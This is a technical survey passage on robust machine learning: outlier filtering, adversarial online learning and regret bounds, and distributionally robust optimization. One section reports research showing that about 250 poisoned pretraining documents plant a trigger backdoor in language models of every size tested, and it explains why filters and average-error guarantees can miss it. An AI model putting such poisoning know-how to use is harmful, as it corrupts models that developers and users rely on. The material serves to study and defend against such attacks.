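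The researchers tested Sever on a spam classifier trained on 4,137 emails from the Enron corpus, each described by 5,116 features. The classifier's error was 3% on clean data. With 1% planted outliers, the most damaging attack they found raised the error to 7.3% with Sever and to between 13.4% and 20.5% with the alternatives, which included removing examples with large losses or large gradients. They also trained a regression model to predict protein activity from 410 features. Its mean squared error was 1.23 without outliers. With 10% outliers, the error was 1.42 with Sever and 1.51 to 2.33 with the alternatives. Most of the alternatives did worse than no defence because they mainly removed good data.

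Sever did less well on spam when the share of outliers rose to 3%. The error stayed at or below 7% in 42 of 48 attacks, but it reached 13.5% in the worst of the other six. Sever could not detect some planted emails at first because the model classified them correctly, which made their gradients zero. These emails did damage only after Sever had removed others. A third round of filtering reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six cases. This result is weaker evidence than the original tests because the researchers chose the extra round after seeing the failures.

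The experiments also used a simpler algorithm than the one in the theorem. It removed a fixed share of the examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, and the researchers set that share using the true fraction of outliers, which a real defender would not know. Both models were linear. For a network with 13 billion parameters, each example's gradient has 13 billion entries, and retraining after every round would multiply the cost of training, the most expensive stage of development.

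A 2025 follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, used robust mean estimation inside DRO and obtained an error of order √ε under bounded variance. Its guarantee covers models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, so it does not apply to deep networks either.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Language model developers collect much of their pretraining data from the public web, where outsiders can alter it. The contamination model describes such an attacker by the fraction of the data they control. Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining data also fixed this fraction, for example at 0.1% of the text. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens. At a fixed fraction, the attacker would have to poison more text as datasets grow, so the attack would become harder.

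Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need to poison a fixed fraction of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They studied backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model produce gibberish.

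The team pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using training data that contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The team measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output, meaning how unpredictable the text was. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and with 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 at all sizes by the end of training.

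One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution by clean text. The pattern also held for fine-tuning and for a different backdoor, which switched a model's output from English to German. When the clean fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned model behaved normally and its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed.

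Two of these backdoors, the gibberish and the change of language, are simple behaviours that researchers can measure without post-training. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether more complex backdoors, such as one that makes an AI agent act harmfully in particular circumstances, would need more poisoned data. The largest model they pretrained had 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to frontier models requires extrapolation.

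They also did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic post-training, and they describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. One earlier study found that a similar gibberish backdoor survived post-training, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than usual for their size. Another found that backdoors were more persistent in larger models, but it did not introduce them during pretraining. In their experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied between set-ups. Developers might therefore remove some backdoors without finding the poisoned documents.

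### Small average error and rare inputs

For the 13-billion-parameter model, ε is about 1.6 in a million, so even the weaker of the filter's two rates, √ε, is about 0.001. For the smallest model, √ε is more than four times larger. By this measure the larger model is safer, yet the same 250 documents backdoored both. This is consistent with the theorems, which bound averages over clean data, because a backdoor affects inputs that hardly ever occur in such data.

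Suppose that a share *q* of clean inputs contains the trigger, and that the backdoor raises the error rate on those inputs by *r*. Its contribution to the average error rate is *qr*. If a theorem guarantees that poisoning raises the average by at most η, and the model does no better than before on other inputs, then

$$r \le \frac{\eta}{q}.$$

An error rate cannot rise by more than 1, so this inequality gives no useful bound when *q* is no larger than η. For example, if one input in a million contains the trigger, a model that fails on every such input has an average error rate only 0.0001 percentage points higher. A guarantee that the average rises by at most 0.1 percentage points would be excellent for most purposes, but it allows an increase a thousand times larger than this one. If the attacker invents a phrase that nobody else uses, *q* is zero. Even training that minimized the clean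 risk perfectly would then put no direct constraint on what the model does after that phrase. An ordinary test set drawn from clean data would almost certainly not contain the phrase, so it would not show how the model responds to it.

Filtering by variance has a related limitation. Points that make up 1.6 millionths of the data add 1 to the variance in some direction only if they lie about 800 standard deviations from the mean in that direction. Poisoned documents with less extreme gradients could pass the filter, though this would have to be tested in practice. Souly and colleagues left defences such as data filtering and backdoor detection to future work.

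Unlike the adversary in robust statistics, an attacker who plants a backdoor can also act after training, by putting the trigger into the model's input. The attacker can therefore present the model with triggered inputs as often as they like, even if such inputs would almost never occur by chance.

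## Regret bounds against an adversarial sequence

Adversarial online learning makes no assumption about where the data come from, so its guarantees hold even against an attacker who chooses every input.

Its basic problem is prediction with expert advice. There are *N* experts, which may be people, models or simply fixed actions. In each of *T* rounds, the learner spreads probabilities over the experts and follows one of them at random. An adversary gives each expert *i* a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and the learner then sees all the losses. With the experts as the fixed choices, the learner's expected sequential regret is

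$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i} \;-\; \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{t,i}.$$

In a Harvard lecture, Procaccia (2026) gave a small example with three actions and three rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Action 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Action 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Learner (plays 2, 2, 3) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
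| Best action in each round | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 |

The first action is the best fixed action, so the learner's sequential regret is 0.30 per round. Savage's regret, applied round by round, compares the learner with the last row of the table and comes to 0.47.

No learner can guarantee small regret in Savage's sense. If the adversary flips a fair coin in each round to decide which of two actions has loss 1 and which has loss 0, every learner has an expected loss of 1/2 per round, while the best action in each round has loss 0. However, a learner can do nearly as well as the best single fixed action, a weaker standard, on every possible sequence.

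### Why the learner must randomize

Guarantees of this kind date back to David Blackwell and James Hannan in the 1950s, according to the abstract of a Princeton University talk, *Learning in an Adversarial World, with Connections to Pricing, Hedging, and Routing*. Blackwell extended the minimax theorem to games whose payoffs are vectors, such as the list of a learner's regrets against each action. Hannan's learner added random noise to each action's past total and chose the action with the best result.

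The learner needs the noise to guarantee sublinear regret. Suppose a learner uses a deterministic rule to choose between two actions, and the adversary always assigns a loss of 1 to the action the rule selects and 0 to the other. Over *T* rounds, the learner loses *T*. One of the two actions loses at most *T*/2, so the regret of any such rule is at least *T*/2.

Randomizing helps only if the adversary must set the losses before seeing which action the learner draws, though it may know the learner's probabilities. If the losses can depend on the action just drawn, regret again grows in proportion to the number of rounds (lecture notes from UBC's *Machine Learning Theory*).

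In the late 1980s Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced the weighted majority algorithm for yes-or-no predictions. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, the learner predicts whatever the weighted majority predicts, and each expert that errs loses half its weight. When the learner errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After *M* mistakes by the learner and *m* by the best expert, the best expert's weight is (1/2)^m and the total is at most N(3/4)^M, so

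$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m \le N\left(\tfrac34\right)^M, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 N).$$

If the best of ten experts makes 100 mistakes, the learner makes at most 248. Milder penalties bring the factor of 2.41 close to 2, but the two-action example shows that no deterministic rule can get below 2.

### The Hedge bound

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's Hedge algorithm (1997) removes the factor of 2 by choosing experts at random in proportion to their weights. It also handles any losses between 0 and 1. All weights start at 1, and after each round

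$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}, \qquad p_{t,i} = \frac{w_{t,i}}{W_t}, \qquad W_t = \sum_{i=1}^N w_{t,i}.$$

The learning rate η controls how fast an expert loses weight. To bound the regret, one follows the total weight W, which mathematicians call a potential. Write *L* for the learner's expected total loss and L\* for the best expert's total loss. Each round multiplies the potential by the average of e^(−ηℓ) under the learner's probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for numbers between 0 and 1, limits that average:

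$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}} \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-\eta \sum_i p_{t,i}\ell_{t,i} + \frac{\eta^2}{8}\Big).$$

Multiplying over all *T* rounds shows that the final potential is at most N·exp(−ηL + η²T/8). It is also at least the best expert's own weight, exp(−ηL\*). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$L - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first term is the cost of starting without knowing which expert is best, and the second is the cost of reacting to noise. The choice η = √(8 ln N / T) makes them equal, and then

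$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}.$$

For N = 10 experts and T = 1,000 rounds, η is 0.136, so a loss of 1 cuts an expert's weight by about 13%. The regret is at most √(1,000 × 2.303 / 2) = 33.9, or 0.034 a round. Over 100,000 rounds, the bound is 339, or 0.0034 a round. With a million experts, the 1,000-round bound is only 83. A learner who doesn't know T in advance can restart the algorithm with a smaller η each time the number of rounds doubles, which multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4.

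An adversary that sets losses by flipping fair coins shows that this bound is nearly the best possible. If every expert's loss in every round is an independent flip, 0 or 1, every learner has an expected loss of T/2, but the luckiest expert's expected loss is lower. For large *N* and *T*, the gap approaches √(T ln N / 2), the same as Hedge's bound. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the gap is about 24, so no algorithm can guarantee an expected regret below about 24, while Hedge guarantees that it is at most 34.

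The bound is stronger for the logarithmic loss used in language model pretraining. If the learner predicts with the weighted mixture of the experts' probabilities and η is 1, the weight update is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities. Total regret then never exceeds ln N, or about 2.3 for ten experts, however long the sequence is.

### Convex losses and partial feedback

Hedge keeps one weight per expert, which is impractical when the choices are all the settings of a model's parameters. If the loss in each round is a convex function of the parameters, the learner can instead use online gradient descent, which Martin Zinkevich analysed in 2003. In each round, the learner takes a step of size η against the gradient *g* of the latest loss. If the result falls outside the permitted set, the learner moves to the nearest permitted point. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan,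 2019) places this branch of the theory at the intersection of optimization and machine learning.

The proof uses the squared distance to the best fixed parameters *u* as its potential. One step changes it as follows:

$$\|w_{t+1}-u\|^2 \le \|w_t-u\|^2 - 2\eta\, g_t^\top (w_t-u) + \eta^2\|g_t\|^2.$$

By convexity, the regret in a round is at most g·(w − u), where *g* is the gradient at the learner's point *w* and *u* is the comparison point. A gradient step after a round with high regret therefore moves the learner closer to *u*, unless the squared length of the step, η²‖g‖², outweighs the gain. If no two permitted points are more than *D* apart and no gradient is longer than *G*, the regret over *T* rounds is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2, and the best step size η reduces this to DG√T. Neural network losses are not convex, so the guarantee does not apply to deep learning, although AdaGrad, a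 forerunner of the Adam optimizer, came out of this kind of analysis.

Sometimes the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, as when a website shows a visitor one advertisement and never learns how the others would have done. Researchers call these bandit problems, after slot machines. The Exp3 algorithm of Peter Auer and colleagues runs Hedge on estimated losses. If it chose an action with probability *p* and saw a loss ℓ, it estimates that action's loss as ℓ/*p* and every other action's loss as 0. Each action's estimate equals its true loss on average, because *p* × ℓ/*p* = ℓ.

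Loss estimates for rarely chosen actions are very noisy, which makes the bound worse. Against an adversary that fixes its sequence in advance, the expected regret is at most √(2TN ln N) for N actions and T rounds. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, this is 215, about six times the bound for a learner who sees every loss. Later work removed the logarithm, which lowers the bound to 141 in this example.

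### From regret to ordinary statistics

Online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound that holds for every sequence into a statistical guarantee for independent examples from one distribution. The learner's parameters in round *t* depend only on earlier examples, so their expected loss on example *t* equals their risk. In expectation, the average risk over all *T* rounds therefore exceeds the best attainable risk by at most the average regret. For convex losses, averaging the parameters gives a single model that satisfies the same bound. Without convexity, the learner can keep the parameters from a randomly chosen round.

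For ten fixed models and 1,000 examples, Hedge with this conversion has an expected excess risk of at most √(ln N / 2n) ≈ 0.034, where N is the number of models and n is the number of examples. The standard argument for ERM on the same models gives the same bound, so allowing for an adversary does not increase it in this case. The conversion also works for some dependent data. Cosma Shalizi's annotated reading list, *Low-Regret Learning* (2012), includes a result by Alekh Agarwal and John Duchi that a low-regret learner generalizes almost as well as the best competing model if the dependence between examples fades quickly enough.

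### A simple class that defeats every learner

For some infinite classes of models, though, an adversary makes an easy problem impossible. A threshold classifier labels a number between 0 and 1 as positive if it is at least *a* and negative otherwise. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative.

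Suppose some threshold fits all the data, and the learner picks any threshold consistent with *n* independent examples. The learner can misclassify a new example only if it falls between the largest negative and the smallest positive example. Such an example is the closest of all *n* + 1 to the true threshold on its side, which has a probability of at most 2/(*n* + 1). After 999 examples, the expected error rate is at most 0.2%.

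An adversary can make the learner wrong every time. It first presents the point 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. If the correct label was positive, the threshold must be at most 0.5, and the adversary presents 0.25 next; if it was negative, the adversary presents 0.75. Each label halves the interval of possible thresholds, so some threshold still fits every label so far. Randomizing helps the learner little, since the adversary can choose each label with a coin flip and make any prediction wrong half the time.

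The Littlestone dimension measures this weakness. It is the greatest depth of a branching tree of questions, each depending on the earlier answers, in which every path of answers agrees with some member of the class. It also equals the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some member of the class makes no mistakes. The dimension is infinite for thresholds. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) notes that this is bleak, because thresholds and their higher-dimensional versions are among the most basic classes in machine learning.

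The dimension is infinite because inputs can be arbitrarily close together. If inputs have only 30 binary digits, the adversary can force at most 30 mistakes. Assuming a margin, meaning that no example lies too close to the boundary, has a similar effect. So does adding a little random noise to the inputs, because the adversary can then no longer reliably place an input inside a very narrow gap.

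Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011) argued that real data are neither independent draws nor chosen by an unrestricted adversary, and analysed games that restrict the adversary's moves. Mathematics does not determine how tight the restrictions should be. The Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht, in *You Play to Win the Game* (2026), calls the choice subjective and notes that imagining a stronger opponent leads to more conservative decisions.

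### Learning to play zero-sum games

Von Neumann's minimax theorem follows from the existence of a no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average regret tends to zero. Procaccia proves it by contradiction. Suppose the row player can guarantee δ less when she commits to her mixture first than when she moves second. Let her use a version of Hedge while her opponent replies optimally to each mixture. Because she always commits first, her average payoff cannot exceed the first mover's guarantee. But the opponent's replies average to a mixture of columns, and some single row earns at least the second mover's guarantee against that mixture. Her average regret is therefore at least δ however long they play, which contradicts the algorithm's no-regret property.

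The same reasoning gives a practical way to solve games. When two players with directly opposed interests both use no-regret algorithms, the averages of their mixtures approach an equilibrium, and the sum of their average regrets limits the error. In the earlier three-action example, where the table's entries range from 0 to 8, the best mixture has a largest expected Savage regret of 1.5. If both sides run Hedge for about 11,300 rounds, the decision-maker's average mixture keeps this regret to at most 1.6. Only the averages have this guarantee, and the mixtures in individual rounds may keep cycling. In games with more players or without directly opposed interests, according to lecture notes from MIT, the guarantee is only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed action.

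Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, is such a game. Georgia Tech's *CS 8803 Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes one player, the adversary, who distributes weight over the training examples, and another who looks for a classifier that does well under those weights. Group DRO later used a Hedge-style update for its adversary, which weights groups instead of single examples.

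No-regret play can win far more than minimax play against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing uniformly at random is the minimax strategy, and it wins nothing on average even from someone who always plays rock. Over 1,000 games with stakes of 1, Hedge would win at least 953 from that opponent, since its regret is at most 47. A cleverer opponent might win up to 47 from Hedge while it learns. For symmetric zero-sum games, *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) gives an algorithm that keeps its expected loss below a constant however long play continues, but still wins an amount proportional to *T* from exploitable opponents.

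### Recht's doubts about the comparator

A learner with low regret can still predict badly if every expert is bad. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who flips a coin is right half the time on average, and so is the best fixed prediction, so the forecaster has zero regret on average, even though anyone who noticed the pattern would be right every day.

Recht (2026), in *Should Have Known Better*, made a similar point using the example of an opponent who thinks of a colour, red or blue, in each round. Regret compares a real player, who can change strategy freely but lacks information, with an imaginary one who knows the whole sequence but must pick a single colour for all rounds. Recht finds this comparison confusing however often he explains it. He thinks people who advertise calibrated predictions use the same sleight of hand, comparing themselves with something their audience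 probably doesn't care about.

Calibration means that events given a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. Recht's *Calibrated Games* (2026) explains how a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can achieve it by keeping track of past errors and correcting for them, provided that the scoring rules are fixed in advance. Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) develops such methods in detail. Calibration is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster understands the subject.

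Recht does see several uses for regret. One is the stochastic bandit problem, where each of two slot machines has a fixed average payout. No policy beats always playing the better machine, so the fixed comparator is the right one. The same reasoning applies to an experiment that has to find the better of two treatments while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. In *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), he writes of adversarial regret that "On its own, I'm not sure that it is a useful concept", but he values it as a step towards results people want. His examples are online-to-batch conversion, the analysis of stochastic gradient descent, and equilibria in zero-sum games, which he calls the backbone of modern poker programs.

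His objection to the comparator is sound, but the learner can reduce the problem by adding better experts, which raises the bound only slowly. In the rain example, adding an expert who predicts alternation raises *N* from 2 to 3 and the bound over 1,000 days from 18.6 to 23.4. The learner would then make at most about 23 mistakes on average instead of 500. It can also compete with the roughly e^43 schedules that switch between ten experts up to five times, with a bound of 147. But counting every possible sequence of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions as an expert raises the bound to 589, which is worse than the 500 mistakes expected from guessing. The learner still needs some idea of what patterns to expect, which the theory does not provide.

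### Opponents who react

Ordinary regret also compares the learner's actions with alternatives while holding the opponent's moves fixed. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying the learner's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner who always defects earns 5 + 999 = 1,004. The regret is zero because no fixed action would have earned more against the opponent's actual moves, but a learner who always cooperated would have earned 3,000 because the opponent would have kept cooperating too.

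Policy regret, which Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari introduced in 2012, compares the learner's earnings with what each fixed action would have earned if the opponent had responded to it throughout. In this example it is 1,996. Arora and colleagues also showed that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than *T* against every opponent with unlimited memory. For instance, an opponent might punish one opening move for ever, and a learner who cannot know which move that is cannot undo the mistake of playing it.

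*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes Repeated Policy Regret, which lets the comparison strategy change over time and respond to the history of play. This regret can grow more slowly than *T* in general only if the comparison strategies change slowly enough and neither they nor the opponents respond to the entire history. Even then, minimizing it is a nonconvex problem, so one of the paper's methods assumes a subroutine that can solve such problems, and another targets only a local version of the goal.

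When all players can minimize this regret, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game. Liu and colleagues also report more cooperative outcomes and higher payoffs in games such as the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each can catch a hare alone. Their conditions exclude the unforgiving opponent, so the new measure fixes the definition of regret but does not overcome the impossibility result.

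### Next-token predictors as players

Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, study a decision-maker who uses a next-token model to predict an opponent's next move and then responds to the prediction. If the opponent's moves come from the distribution the model has learned, always choosing the best response gives an expected regret of at most zero. But an opponent can depart from that distribution, and an adversary can make this rule fail badly whatever the model, because the rule is deterministic.

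Against an adversarial sequence, the decision-maker can randomize, choosing actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their predicted payoffs. This is the softmax rule that language models use to sample tokens, here with temperature 1/√T, and it gives low regret when the predictions come from a suitable model. One such model, the Pólya urn, gives each move a probability proportional to one plus the number of times it has occurred. After six 1s and two 0s, the probability that the next move is 1 is therefore 7/10. Softmax responses to these predictions closely imitate Hedge.

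Other models remain exploitable. A model that always gives 1 a probability of one third leads the decision-maker to guess 0 almost every time, and an adversary who always plays 1 beats it. (The paper has the adversary play all 0s, apparently a slip.)

Mohri and colleagues prove that any model that takes the whole history as input can be made safe with very little change. The modified model follows the original until the decision-maker's regret exceeds Hedge's by a set margin, and then switches to the urn. If the sequence comes from the original distribution, a switch is very unlikely. The total variation distance between the old and new distributions, the largest difference in the probability they give any event, is at most |A|T^(−α), where |A| is the number of actions and the designer chooses α. (The abstract calls this exponentially close, but for a fixed α the bound shrinks only as a power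 of *T*.) With two actions, T = 1,000 and α = 2, the bound is two in a million. But the margin at the end of a sequence that long is large, about 0.43 a round, compared with the 0.5 limit on regret from random guessing between two options. After a million rounds the margin is about 0.02.

A limited context window can make this repair impossible. Two sources may produce the same distribution of short passages but disagree about almost every next token, and a model that sees only such passages cannot distinguish the sources. For a window half as long as the sequence, Mohri and colleagues construct a model for which every alternative with the same window either lies more than 1/24 from it in total variation or has a worst-case regret above 1/24 per round. A longer window solves the problem, and the regret shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the extra length.

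A transformer can approximately implement the switching rule with four extra layers, but ordinary training would not produce the rule. When two distributions are this close, no training procedure can efficiently tell their samples apart, so a safe model and an exploitable one fit the data equally well, much as a backdoored model and a clean one do on ordinary text.

The team therefore added to the training data urn sequences on which the original model had high regret, and trained only on the part of each sequence after the regret became high. They used a three-layer transformer on sequences of 1,024 bits. In the original data, each bit had a one-third probability of being 1 in the first half of the sequence and a two-thirds probability in the second. The modified model kept the original's regret of about −0.16 on such sequences. This regret is negative because the model anticipates the change,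 which no fixed guess can do. On all eight processes in the test, the modified model's regret shrank towards zero. Its next-token predictions differed from the original's by 0.02 to 0.03 on average, compared with 0.016 between two copies of the original trained from different random seeds. Over whole sequences the distance was about 0.7, compared with 0.42 between the copies, which is far from the negligible distance in the theorem. All eight processes generated bits without regard to the model's guesses, so the experiment tested the model under changed conditions more than against an opponent looking for weaknesses.

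## Optimizing against a set of possible distributions

In distributionally robust optimization, the adversary makes a single choice, a test distribution from the ambiguity set. If $L(w,z)$ is the loss of a model with parameters *w* on an example *z*, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the ambiguity set, DRO solves

$$\min_w \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(w,z)\big].$$

If the set contains only one distribution, DRO is ordinary risk minimization. If it contains every distribution over some range of cases, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst case. DRO mostly uses sets between these extremes.

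*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, traces the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Suppose demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and each newspaper costs 1, sells for 5 and is worthless if unsold. Ordering 115 newspapers maximizes the worst-case expected profit. The expected profit from that order is lowest, at 360, when demand is 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. A newsvendor who assumed normally distributed demand would order about 117, so planning for the worst case hardly changes the order in this example.

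### What the adversary may change

Scarf's ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Early DRO research mostly used such moment sets. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so even when the modeller knows the moments exactly, the set still contains implausible distributions, such as one where demand is always either 90 or 140.

In the 2010s researchers turned to sets of distributions that lie close to the observed data. One way to measure closeness is an f-divergence,

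$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right)\right],$$

where *q*/*p* is the factor by which the adversary changes the probability of an example and *f* is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(s) = s log s gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(s) = (s − 1)² gives the Pearson divergence. In most uses the adversary can only reweight the examples in the training set.

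The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. An adversary limited by this distance can therefore put probability on examples that nobody has observed. In group DRO, the modeller divides the data into groups, for example by language or hospital, and the adversary may change only the weight of each group.

| Ambiguity set | What the adversary may do | Main weakness |
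|---|---|---|
| Moments | Choose any distribution with the given moments | Includes implausible distributions however much data there is |
| f-divergence | Reweight single observed examples | Cannot add unseen cases, and favours outliers |
| Wasserstein | Move examples a limited average distance | Needs a meaningful distance between examples |
| Groups | Reweight whole groups | Someone has to define the groups, and shifts within a group go unprotected |

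### Reweighting the hardest examples

Suppose a model has a loss of 1 on each of eight training examples, 5 on a ninth and 9 on a tenth. The average loss is 2.2. Now let the adversary multiply the weight of any example by up to five, as long as the weights still add up to 1. It will put half the weight on each of the two hardest examples, which raises the loss to 7.

This is the average loss on the worst fifth of the examples, or the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.2. In general, CVaR at level α is the worst-case loss when no weight may rise by more than a factor of 1/α. It also has a dual form that doesn't mention the adversary:

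$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) = \min_{\eta}\;\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

In the example, every threshold η between 1 and 5 attains the minimum. At η = 3, the formula gives 3 + 5 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 6) = 7. Examples with losses below the threshold contribute nothing to the gradient, so a training step on this objective uses only the two examples with the highest losses. CVaR came from finance, where analysts wanted to measure how severe bad outcomes are. It is a coherent risk measure, and in 1999 Artzner and colleagues showed that such measures correspond to worst-case expectations over sets of distributions.

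The Pearson divergence spreads the adversary's attention more widely. Write *s* for the factor by which it multiplies an example's weight. These factors average 1, and E[(s − 1)²] may be at most the radius *r*. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the adversary can then raise the average loss by

$$\mathbb{E}[sL] - \mathbb{E}[L] = \mathbb{E}\big[(s-1)(L-\mathbb{E}[L])\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{r}\,\cdot\,\mathrm{sd}(L).$$

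The bound is exact as long as none of the adversary's best factors is negative. The ten losses have a mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 2.56, so a radius of 0.25 gives a worst-case loss of 2.2 + √0.25 × 2.56 = 3.48. The adversary reaches it by multiplying the weight on the largest loss by 2.33, on the second largest by 1.55 and on each of the others by 0.77.

Other smooth f-divergences behave the same way when the radius is small, apart from a constant factor. Minimizing their worst-case loss is therefore close to minimizing the mean loss plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. Researchers usually call this variance regularization, although the penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation. DRO has a computational advantage over adding the penalty directly, because a worst-case expectation of convex losses is always convex. The mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation need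 not be convex in the parameters, even if each loss is, and minimizing a combination of mean and variance can be NP-hard.

The dual for a general f-divergence set has the same structure as the one for CVaR:

$$\sup_{D_f(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;=\; \inf_{\eta,\;\lambda\ge 0}\;\Big\{\eta + \lambda r + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\Big[f^*\!\Big(\frac{L-\eta}{\lambda}\Big)\Big]\Big\},$$

where f\* is the convex conjugate of *f*. The search over all distributions becomes a search over two numbers. But stochastic gradient methods tend to be unstable on this dual. Namkoong and Duchi therefore returned to the game in 2016 and gave the adversary a bandit algorithm of the kind used in online learning.

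### Moving examples, and adversarial training

Wasserstein DRO leads to a penalty on the model's sensitivity to its inputs. If moving an example by a distance *s* can change the loss by at most *Ks*, then an adversary that can move examples by an average distance of at most *r* can raise the risk by at most *rK*. The smallest such *K* is the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

Take logistic regression with labels of +1 or −1 and loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)), and let the adversary move the inputs but not the labels. The Lipschitz constant is the length of *w*, and Wasserstein DRO is the same as minimizing

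$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\big) + r\,\|w\|.$$

With w = (3, 4) and r = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, the norm becomes the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and the penalty rises to 0.7. Adding such a penalty to keep coefficients small therefore also protects the model against a specific set of shifts.

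The budget limits only the average movement, so the adversary can get arbitrarily close to the bound by moving a tiny share of the examples extremely far, which is an odd kind of distribution shift. Squared loss grows faster than distance, so this strategy makes its worst-case risk infinite. A version of the distance that averages squared movements avoids this problem. For small *r* and smooth losses, the resulting penalty is *r* times the root mean square of the loss's gradient with respect to the inputs.

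Adversarial training is a related method that limits how far each example can move separately. Researchers developed it after finding that nearly invisible changes to an image could make a vision model misclassify it. At each step, the algorithm replaces the inputs with the highest-loss versions it can find within a distance κ, then updates the model on those. For the logistic model above, if each coordinate can change by at most κ = 0.1, an example's y w·x can fall from 1 to 1 − 0.1 × 7 = 0.3, which raises its loss from 0.31 to 0.55. A deep network has no such formula, so the algorithm must search for the worst input. Sinha and colleagues showed in 2018 that this search becomes easy when the required robustness is small enough, because a penalty on movement then makes this maximization problem concave.

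*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) expresses adversarial training as DRO over all transformations that leave an image visually indistinguishable from the original. Nobody has a reliable formula for "visually indistinguishable", so practitioners bound the pixel changes instead. A tight bound excludes some changes that people would not notice but that can still fool the model, while a loose bound allows changes that alter what the image shows.

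### How large to make the set

The right radius depends on the reason for using DRO. If the test data will come from the training distribution, the modeller is guarding only against sampling error, and the ambiguity set should shrink as the data accumulate. The sampling error of an average over *n* examples shrinks like 1/√n. If the DRO penalty shrinks faster than this, it becomes negligible and the method behaves like ERM. If it shrinks at the same rate, it acts as a regularizer of about the same size as the sampling error. If it shrinks more slowly, it eventually dominates the sampling error, and the shape of the ambiguity set then determines how the solution differs from ERM's.

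The critical rate corresponds to a radius of order 1/√n for Wasserstein sets and 1/n for Pearson sets, whose penalty depends on √r. If the Pearson radius is 3.84/n, the worst-case loss of a fixed model is its average loss plus 1.96 standard errors, which is the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. For 1,000 examples with losses in the same proportions as above, the worst-case loss is 2.2 + 1.96 × 2.56/√1,000 = 2.36.

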